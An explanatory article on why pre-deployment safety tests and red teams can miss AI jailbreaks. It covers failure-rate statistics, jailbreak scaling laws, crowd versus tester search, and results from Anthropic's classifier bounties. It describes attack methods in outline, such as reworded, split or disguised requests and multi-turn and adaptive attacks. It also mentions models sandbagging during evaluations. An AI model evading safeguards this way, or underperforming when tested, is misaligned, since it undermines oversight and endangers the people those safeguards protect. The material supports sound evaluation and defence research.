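# Distribution shift between AI safety evaluation and deployment, and the search for jailbreaks

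## What a safety test shows, and what it assumes about deployment

Distribution shift between safety evaluation and deployment is any difference between the conditions of testing and later use that can change how often an AI model misbehaves. Before release, developers give the model a set of requests, grade the answers and count the bad ones. If they find few or none, they conclude that the model will behave acceptably once the public has it. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these results, so a gap between testing and use can result in the release of a model with failures that nobody has yet seen.

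Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or carry on a conversation. Because these models accept any text, a test can cover only a tiny fraction of what users may send, and developers can only infer how the model will behave on the rest.

### Terms

*Behavioural safety evidence* is evidence about a model's safety that comes from observing its outputs on chosen inputs. In principle, a developer could also look for evidence of safety in the model's internal computations, or prove mathematically that the model is safe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, concludes that neither method can replace testing yet. It reports that analysis of internal computations remains uncommon and that the proofs do not scale to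 large models.

The *evaluation distribution* is the population of inputs and conditions that a model is given in testing, and the *deployment distribution* is the population it is given in real use. A distribution, in the statistical sense used here, includes how often each input occurs as well as which inputs occur. Two distributions can therefore contain the same requests and still differ, for instance if one test prompt in ten is about poisons and one user request in a million is.

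*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also run *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful, and they monitor use and ban accounts. A *jailbreak* is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Jailbreaks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's refusal training. Some jailbreaks yield a single answer, but a *universal jailbreak* is one method that works for a whole class of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to someone planning a long project. A *red team* is a group of people or programs that tries to break the safeguards at the developer's request, so that the developer can learn from the attempts.

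### Where the inference can fail

Developers use safety tests to infer that a model that behaved well on the test inputs will also behave well in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this inference. A developer samples queries from the evaluation distribution and checks the outputs for a particular behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for making chlorine gas. After release, users send queries from the deployment distribution. For the most serious harms, even one bad output is too many, so the developer wants to know the probability of at least one among all the outputs users will receive, but has only a count from the test.

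Four things can make the count a poor guide to the probability. Users may send inputs unlike any the testers tried. They will also send far more inputs than the testers did. Some users will look for failures and adjust each attempt based on the result of the last. And the model, or the product around it, may respond differently in deployment even to an input the testers did try.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a partly overlapping list of problems. Test suites may be too narrow to cover the uses that provoke misbehaviour, testers pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Williams and colleagues still consider tests with hard prompts crucial for stressing a model in situations that rarely arise. But a 20% failure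 rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty does not predict that one user in five will get a bad answer. It is also not obvious how to correct the figure, because hard prompts overstate how often some failures occur and miss others that harmless-looking requests cause.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a safety test differs from deployment only in the number of prompts. The test prompts are then a random sample of what users will send, the model behaves the same way in both settings, and nobody is searching for failures. If the test finds no failures, how much can we conclude about deployment?

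Let *p* be the true failure rate, the chance that a randomly drawn request produces a bad output. The chance that *n* independent test queries all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that remains credible after a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper limit on the failure rate the rule of three. The approximation is good once *n* exceeds about 30. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

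After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases, as a calculation for several possible rates shows.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 test prompts show no failure | Expected failures in 10 million requests |
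|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 10 |

A model that fails once in 100,000 requests will nearly always pass the test, then fail about 100 times in its first 10 million requests after deployment. That is an excellent record if the failures are rude answers, but the clean test gives almost no reassurance if they are working recipes for a nerve agent. To lower the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10 million requests, the developer would need 30 million test prompts without a failure. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

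The same calculation applies when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends the 3/*n* limit and warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. In an AI test, detection depends on the person or program that grades the answers. If the grader recognises only half of the bad answers, 1,000 prompts with no detected failures count as only 500, and the limit doubles to 0.6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) notes that drug studies tend to define safety outcomes less precisely than a drug's benefits, and that random classification errors usually hide a real effect. AI tests also have outcomes that are hard to define, such as whether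 an answer would be useful to a poisoner.

The derivation also assumes that queries are independent, but testers often write a few templates and vary them. If 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, and all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 50 independent draws and the limit is 6%.

### Scale and shift are separate problems

The calculation so far assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues stress that even then, a test can miss failures because deployment involves many more queries. They propose extrapolating from the test queries to rarer failures. This can address the problem of scale, as can testing more queries, but neither method corrects for a shift in distribution.

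Suppose that 1% of user requests are of a kind the test never included, such as requests in languages the testers do not speak. This is a realistic concern, since Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. The 1,000 clean prompts limit the failure rate on the other 99% of requests to 0.3%, but they give no information about the missing 1%, and in the worst case the model fails on every such request. The limit for all requests together is therefore 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%, which is 130,000 failures in 10 million requests instead of 30,000. If the developer then runs a million prompts of the old kind and all are clean, the limit falls to about 1%, and no amount of further testing with such prompts can bring it below 1%.

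Refusal training may well carry over from one language to another, as a developer might argue, but this is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence. Tests on the clean prompts can't provide it.

Jones and colleagues think a beta test, a trial release to a limited group whose requests then serve as test inputs, can address some of the shift, but not changes over time. Beta testers may also differ from typical users. Hammad and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where study volunteers may be more health-conscious than the average patient, or further advanced in their illness. Random assignment can keep the comparison within such a study fair, but the result may still not apply to the general population.

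### Nobody draws a jailbreak at random

A person looking for a jailbreak tries a request, reads the refusal, changes the wording and tries again. Once a method works, they repeat it and may share it. These requests are not random draws, so the 3/*n* limit does not apply to them, even when it is correct for random requests.

A phrasing could defeat a model's safeguards every time but turn up by chance only once in a billion requests. Even a test of a million prompts would almost certainly miss it. But if one user finds it and posts it, 10,000 people might send it within a week. If the model receives 10 million requests that week, the failure rate would rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand because the deployment distribution has changed, even though the model hasn't.

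A new group of users who write in another language might happen to find a flaw, but people who search for flaws adjust their requests towards whatever the safeguards fail to block, so search is treated separately from other differences in inputs. How soon they succeed depends on how much effort they put in compared with the testers. Bengio and colleagues point to an initiative that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. They also report that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

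Developers employ red teams to search for jailbreaks. Red-teaming imitates an attacker better than a random sample of requests could, and it may be harsher than real use, since a skilled red-teamer is more inventive than nearly all customers. If the team finds a jailbreak, that shows the model has one, but a failure to find any is much harder to interpret. The attempts were neither independent nor drawn from the population of requests that users will send, so their number does not put a limit on the failure rate. Bengio and colleagues warn that an absence of identified risks does not imply low risk, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. The outcome can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. A clean result therefore shows only that a particular group failed with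 a particular amount of effort. To conclude that the model is safe in use, a developer must also assume something about how that effort compares with the effort of later attackers.

### A different system in use

Even if the test inputs matched those in deployment exactly, the results might not carry over, because outputs also depend on the system that produces them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface or content filters. Testing the model alone therefore does not test the system. And if the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to web search after release, the earlier results apply to a different system from the one people are using.

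The model may also respond differently when an input looks like a test. Experiments have produced "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its capabilities during an evaluation. It is uncertain how far this laboratory behaviour carries over to deployed models. Where it does, a larger sample does not help, because the added prompts may also look like tests.

### The official statement of the problem

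Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, describe all this as part of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. One of the main developments they report since their first edition of January 2025 is that reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder, because models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

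They give three limitations of current testing, some more relevant to distribution shift than others. One is that many benchmarks, or standardised tests, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. This flaw is in the test itself and would remain even if testing and deployment conditions were identical.

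Benchmark scores also predict real behaviour poorly. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only during deployment. That seems a little strong, because a study did find these errors, so a test can catch them once someone thinks to look. In their other example, which is closer to actual use, models with strong benchmark results in a medical setting still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

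The remaining limitation, which matters most for jailbreaks, is that testers cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, because its possible uses are too diverse. Bengio and colleagues give the past-tense trick as their example. For a similar reason, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

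In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Even the mathematical proofs that some researchers hope to construct depend on the assumption that the testing context matches the deployment context.

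## Why many users find jailbreaks that a few testers miss

Suppose that 20 red-teamers each spend a month, or about 150 hours, trying to get past a model's safeguards, for a total of about 3,000 hours. After release, 100,000 members of the public spend half an hour each trying to do the same, or 50,000 hours altogether. Few of them have a red-teamer's skill, but as a group they search almost 17 times as long.

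### Hours of search

Let *h* be the chance that one hour of search finds a jailbreak, and assume for now that *h* is the same for every hour and every person. As with clean test prompts, the chance that *T* hours all pass without a find is (1 − *h*)ᵀ, or almost exactly exp(−*hT*) for small *h*, so

chance of at least one find in *T* hours = 1 − exp(−*hT*).

If *h* is 1 in 10,000, the testers' 3,000 hours give *hT* = 0.3 and a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak. The public's 50,000 hours give *hT* = 5 and a 99.3% chance. The most likely outcome, at 74%, is that the testers find nothing and the public then finds one.

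If testers and users searched equally long, the chance that testers miss a jailbreak and users find it could not exceed 25% for any value of *h*. Testers would probably also find a jailbreak that is easy for users to find, and users would probably also miss one that is hard for testers to find. When users search 17 times as long as testers, the chance can reach 79%.

These numbers are illustrative. In practice, a developer would not know *h* but would know how long the testers searched. If the testers find no jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the 3/*n* limit applies with hours in place of prompts, so *h* is at most 0.001 an hour with 95% confidence. The public could still average up to 50 finds in 50,000 hours of searching. To show that the public has at most a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak in that time, the developer would need a limit of about one in a million per hour. That would require about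 3 million hours of testing without a find, or around 80 years for the same 20 people.

### Unequal and repeated hours

In the model, an hour of casual use is as likely to uncover the jailbreak as an hour of expert testing. If an hour of testing is instead equivalent to ten hours of casual use, the testers' chance of finding the jailbreak rises from 26% to 95%, which leaves much less for the public to discover.

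Some users try much harder than others. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public site with challenges such as getting a language model to reveal a secret it has been told to keep. Of these people, 41% never solved a challenge and half made 18 attempts or fewer, while one person made 37,698, nearly 18% of the total. Counting users can therefore exaggerate how much effective searching the public does.

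Users also repeat one another's work. If every idea occurs to ten people, the public's 50,000 hours contain only 5,000 hours of distinct search, and the chance of a find falls from 99.3% to 39%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which examines automated attacks, similarly argues that a count of attempts means little unless the attempts differ. The difference can come from random variation in the prompts, or from randomness in the target model or its defences. A repeated prompt can therefore still succeed where the first attempt failed, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer one person after refusing another.

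Another mistake is to treat *h* as a single number. Suppose that half of all models have a jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours to find on average, and the other half have one that takes 100,000. Then 3,000 hours of testing find a jailbreak in 49% of models. Fitting a single *h* to this result gives about 1 in 4,500, and we would then expect 50,000 hours of searching to find a jailbreak in practically every model. The correct figure is 70%, because searchers soon find the easy jailbreaks and are left with the hard ones. If 3,000 hours of testing find no jailbreak in a model, the chance that the public finds one in the next 50,000 hours is 42%. That is still far too high if the jailbreak unlocks help with weapons, but it is much lower than the estimate from a single *h*.

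### Success against the number of attempts

Hours of search are hard to count, so researchers usually count attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and sent each one to a model up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text, until one version got a harmful answer. This method requires no skill and no access to the model's internals. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests succeeded when sent once without changes. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 varied attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded for half of the requests, and 10,000 succeeded for 89%.

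Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and the figures do not show how a full set of safeguards would have performed. Hughes and colleagues switched off Google's optional safety filter, for instance, because they expected an attacker to do the same. In a discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the results considerably. A company might also ban an account that sends thousands of versions of the same dangerous request. But the experiment shows that a test with one attempt per request can make a model look almost perfectly safe when a hundred attempts would jailbreak it.

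Hughes and colleagues found that success rose in a fairly regular way. If *S* is the share of requests that succeed within *N* attempts, then approximately

−log *S* = *a* · *N*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the attack. This is a power law. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a *b* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log *S*. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although the predictions were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

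Under the search model, we would expect an exponential here. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. For any single request, −log *S* does fall exponentially with the number of attempts. But requests vary in difficulty, and a few are very hard. The easy ones succeed early, after which the average depends on the hard ones and improves much more slowly. The same effect appears in the example with two kinds of model. One model in the study, a version of Llama 3, lacked the long tail of very hard requests, and its average did not follow a power law.

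Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method. They make *n* attempts at each request, estimate how widely the requests vary in difficulty, and extrapolate to a larger number *N*:

1 − *S*(*N*) ≈ (1 − *S*(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^α.

The constant α is small when many requests are very resistant. For example, if 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% (0.6 × 0.1^0.3) still fail after 1,000 attempts, so the success rate rises to about 70%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

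They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A developer who tests each attack only once could therefore prepare for the wrong one. α applies only to the requests, attack and grader used to fit it, and Feng and colleagues warn that the forecast may change if the distribution of requests does.

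The curve may not be a power law. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent drifts upwards as attempts increase. If so, a forecast with a fixed exponent would underestimate the success of a very persistent attacker. Biroli's evidence comes from small open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), whose experiments include the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5, derives a power law for attacks that influence the model weakly and an exponential for stronger ones. Biroli thinks an apparent switch from one to the other could result from too few requests in the dataset. The curves may be hard to tell apart over the range that researchers test, but their predictions could differ greatly at the number of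 attempts the public makes.

Grading errors are another reason for caution. Suppose a grader mistakes one harmless answer in 1,000 for a jailbreak. After 100 attempts at each request, about 10% of requests would have at least one false success, and after 10,000 attempts practically all of them would. Hughes and colleagues checked apparent jailbreaks by hand for this reason. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the measured success rate of repeating unchanged requests was 100% when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

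### Different people try different things

The public finds jailbreaks that small teams miss partly because it includes more kinds of people. On the hardest of the Crucible challenges, 311 users made 55,201 attempts, and only 14 of the users succeeded. If a developer had picked ten of the 311 at random as a red team, there would have been a 63% chance that none of the 14 were on it. That team would have reported that the defence held, even if every member had worked hard. Professional red-teamers would presumably do better than ten random users, but a small team always risks leaving out the person with the right idea.

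A contest run by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*, allows a more direct comparison between a crowd and its members. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attempting prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while it works for someone else. An automated search also attempted 29 of the scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in each of those 29. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. The automated search succeeded in 69%, more than either of the other two people.

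The crowd's perfect score combines the efforts of up to several hundred people per scenario, whereas the automated search had one run of at most 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the automated search's results, because they varied a lot from run to run. Most runs also stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. If people get stuck in a similar way, 500 people who each start afresh will find more jailbreaks than one person who works 500 times as long. The search model can't represent this because it only counts total hours.

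A team can also miss a jailbreak because it tests the wrong kinds of attack. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues studied four defences whose developers had tested them mainly with automated, single-message attacks. Li and colleagues instead asked experienced red-teamers to attack the defended models over whole conversations. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, each for at most 30 minutes, and human reviewers and a language model checked the successes.

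| Defence | Human conversations | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

On the fourth defence, Cygnet, the human success rate was 70.4%. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but under different conditions. Li and colleagues advise caution in all these comparisons because the human attackers could do things the automated ones could not. That difference matters to a developer because ordinary users can also reply to a refusal, and no number of extra single-message attacks would have tested what happens when they do. The human search was also short. With three people spending up to half an hour each on every request, each defence faced at most 360 hours of human effort, and successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

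Attackers' skills may matter as much as the format of the attack. In another experiment, Li and colleagues attacked a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from it. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours in total. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, twice as many as the automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues suspect that extracting such highly technical knowledge may require expertise in the subject. A widely used model is likely to have some biologists among its users, even if its red team had none.

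### Attackers who adapt, and better tools

Testers often check a defence against a fixed list of known jailbreaks. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but an attacker who knows about the defence will try other prompts. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They built attacks that propose prompts, score the results and revise the best candidates, choosing a version to suit each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Ten of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two targeted jailbreaks, and they failed in 98% and 100% of cases.

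Testing only with fixed attacks can also make a model with no added defence look safer than it is. A standard attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and half of its successes took 58 queries or fewer. Adding a detector called PIGuard reduced the search's success rate to 49%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 72% to 54%.

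Nasr and colleagues tested defences against determined attackers. They deliberately gave these attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, the detector's confidence score, which most users would never see. They accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results are weak evidence of how soon the public would break a defence, but they do undermine the claim that a defence is strong if old attacks rarely succeed against it.

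Automation makes this kind of search practical at scale. Mulla and colleagues compared people who used scripts on Crucible with people who typed every message. Counting each pair of user and challenge once, people who used any automation solved 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for the rest. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded, so the larger number of attempts might explain much of the advantage.

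The comparison is not a controlled experiment, however, so the 22-point gap does not show how much automation would help the average user. People who write scripts may already be more skilled or more persistent, and only 347 combinations, about 5% of the total, involved automation. Mulla and colleagues also point out that users have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. The two groups therefore faced a different mix of challenges.

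A script can also use a language model to write the attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer that tests its newest model with an older, weaker attacker may therefore get a reassuring result only because the attacker is weak. The findings also suggest that an unchanged model becomes easier to break after release, as the public gains access to more capable attackers.

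New research can have a similar effect. Suppose a jailbreak is much harder to find, with *h* at one in a million. The public would have only a 5% chance of finding it in 50,000 hours. If somebody publishes a technique halfway through that makes each remaining hour 100 times as productive, the chance rises to 92%. Testers working before release can't use a technique that nobody has invented yet, however long they test.

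### One find can serve everyone

With *h* at 1 in 10,000, a person who searches for half an hour has a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding a jailbreak, so about five of the 100,000 users would find it on their own. Once one of them posts it, all the others can use it too.

Sharing also shortens the wait for a user who is willing to copy a jailbreak, because the public searches far more than any one user does. Somebody who searches alone for half an hour a day would need about 55 years, on average, to find this jailbreak. If the public's 50,000 hours are spread evenly over a month, someone first finds it after six days on average.

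A copied jailbreak may not work on the first try. When Hughes and colleagues sent previously successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. If that rate held for every prompt, five attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success. Software can also help users choose from a collection of known jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), automated selection from only the ten weakest jailbreaks in the collection succeeded about half the time on average across 15 models, compared with about 20% for unguided choice. Public sharing also helps the developer, who can read the same posts and fix the flaw.

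### Estimating what remains to be found

A red team that has found some jailbreak methods would like to know how many it has missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they didn't catch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to automated software testing, treating each test input as an insect and each distinct program behaviour as a species. The same approach could be used for jailbreaks, with each jailbreak method as a species, although the paper's evidence comes only from conventional software.

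The simplest of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate. If a sample contains *n* finds, and *f*₁ of them belong to species that appear only once, the chance that the next find belongs to a new species is about *f*₁/*n*.

Suppose a red team reports 40 successful jailbreaks. Fifteen use one method, nine use a second, six use a third and four use a fourth. The remaining six each use a method that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next successful jailbreak uses a new method is 6/40, or 15%. If any one of the 40 had been found last, its method would have been new only if it was one of those six. The next jailbreak should use a new method about as often.

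If the team needed 2,000 attempts to get its 40 jailbreaks, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new method is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. The team could then expect at most about six new methods from another 2,000 attempts of the same kind. A team that keeps finding new methods has good reason to continue, but if it keeps finding the same four, it may have nearly exhausted its current approach.

A team that has found no jailbreaks has no methods to count. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how software testers who have found no errors can still use the Good–Turing estimate to put an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. This requires testers to sort harmless behaviour into species too, for example by the path each input takes through the program. An error would then be a new species, so the chance of finding one cannot exceed the chance of finding any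 new species. It is less obvious how to sort a chatbot's refusals into species, and the bound would depend on how finely the testers divided them.

The estimate also assumes that each find is drawn independently from the same population, but searchers learn from what they have found. Böhme tested the method on AFL, a program that learns in this way by altering earlier inputs that proved interesting to generate new ones. Over a combined 8.2 months of testing on six open-source programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias, which shrank as the number of inputs grew.

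Human searchers may distort the estimate more. A red-teamer who finds a good method may keep reusing it on other requests, which fills the sample with repeats and makes the estimate too low. A bounty programme that pays only for new methods makes the estimate too high, because people don't report repeats and nearly every method in the sample appears only once.

Even a good estimate applies only to the next find by the same kind of searcher. If all 40 jailbreaks came from testers who typed their prompts by hand, the 15% does not apply to users who run scripts overnight, whose first find could be a method the testers would never have tried.

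## What testers found before release and what others found afterwards

There are published figures for a few real systems on who searched for jailbreaks, for how long and with what result. The most complete figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has had several groups attack successive versions of one defence.

### The invited red team

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this defence. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution" of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

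Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants and gave them ten forbidden questions to get the model to answer. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as the answers of a helpful-only model, a version without safeguards that answers every request. Over two months, 183 people actively took part, and Anthropic paid $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high, because they calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours.

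None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the answers had to be as detailed as the helpful-only model's, none answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six to that standard by combining several reports. Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length.

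One report did appear to answer everything, but it relied on a fault in the test site, which could display up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of words, after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair when judging the classifiers alone. But an attacker would not care which component had failed, and a released product can have similar faults.

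Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the programme asked only for a universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues set that goal because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. A jailbreak with an independent 60% chance of giving a detailed answer at each of ten steps would give all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker could find some of the missing answers in a textbook. The argument also does not apply to harms that require only one answer.

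The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, so no company could have released it in that form. This is a bigger problem for using the result as evidence about deployment.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then built a usable version by expanding the list of permitted content, resetting the thresholds and training the classifiers on more varied examples. The new classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. They cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

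In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week. Its web post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The number of users who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count may leave out people who tried and passed none. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

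Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of one answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

More people searched in the public challenge, but they spent fewer hours in total than the central estimate for the invited group. The amount of search therefore does not explain why the public found what the invited testers had missed, but chance might. If both systems were equally hard to break, and one universal jailbreak turned up at random somewhere in the 8,420 hours of the two rounds, there would be a 44% chance that it turned up in the public challenge. If the borderline jailbreak also counts, the chance that both turned up there is still 19%.

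The systems were probably not equally hard to break, since one of them refused nearly half of all traffic. The questions, prizes, selection of participants and feedback also changed. Most invited testers could resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed, while the public could use an automatic grader repeatedly. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions in an answer to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Both differences made the challenge easier than a real attack, though a released product is available for much longer than a week.

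### Four more versions

The bounty hunters went on to attack later versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. They found two weaknesses in the "last-generation" system, which had separate input and output classifiers like the original. They could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, and they could get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which was not given the question, would not recognise it. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. To save money, it then put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. In the final, production version, the cheap classifier reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

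In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that answered more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. A universal jailbreak answered all eight.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
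| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the last-generation system reported an average of 27 hours of work. This figure understates the total search time per jailbreak because it leaves out the hours of everyone who searched and failed. The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took its finder 100 hours.

In some ways, the production system's record is more impressive than the prototype's. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, which makes it practical for Anthropic to run, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. But they sent it 198,000 queries, far fewer than they sent the last-generation system. If universal jailbreaks were as common per query as in that system, we would expect testers to find 1.1, with a 32% chance of finding none. For high-risk jailbreaks,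 we would expect 3.7, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. These figures are only a rough guide because they treat the queries as independent, which they are not. Based on them, the production system is probably better, but the failure to find a universal jailbreak could easily be luck.

Bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, after almost three times as many queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both groups tested the same system, unlike in the comparison between the prototype and the public challenge, so this result shows directly that a more skilled group can find jailbreaks where another group found none.

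A universal jailbreak does not always give its user the full abilities of the model, because disguising requests and answers makes the model's task harder. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, since the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

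### Hours of expert work

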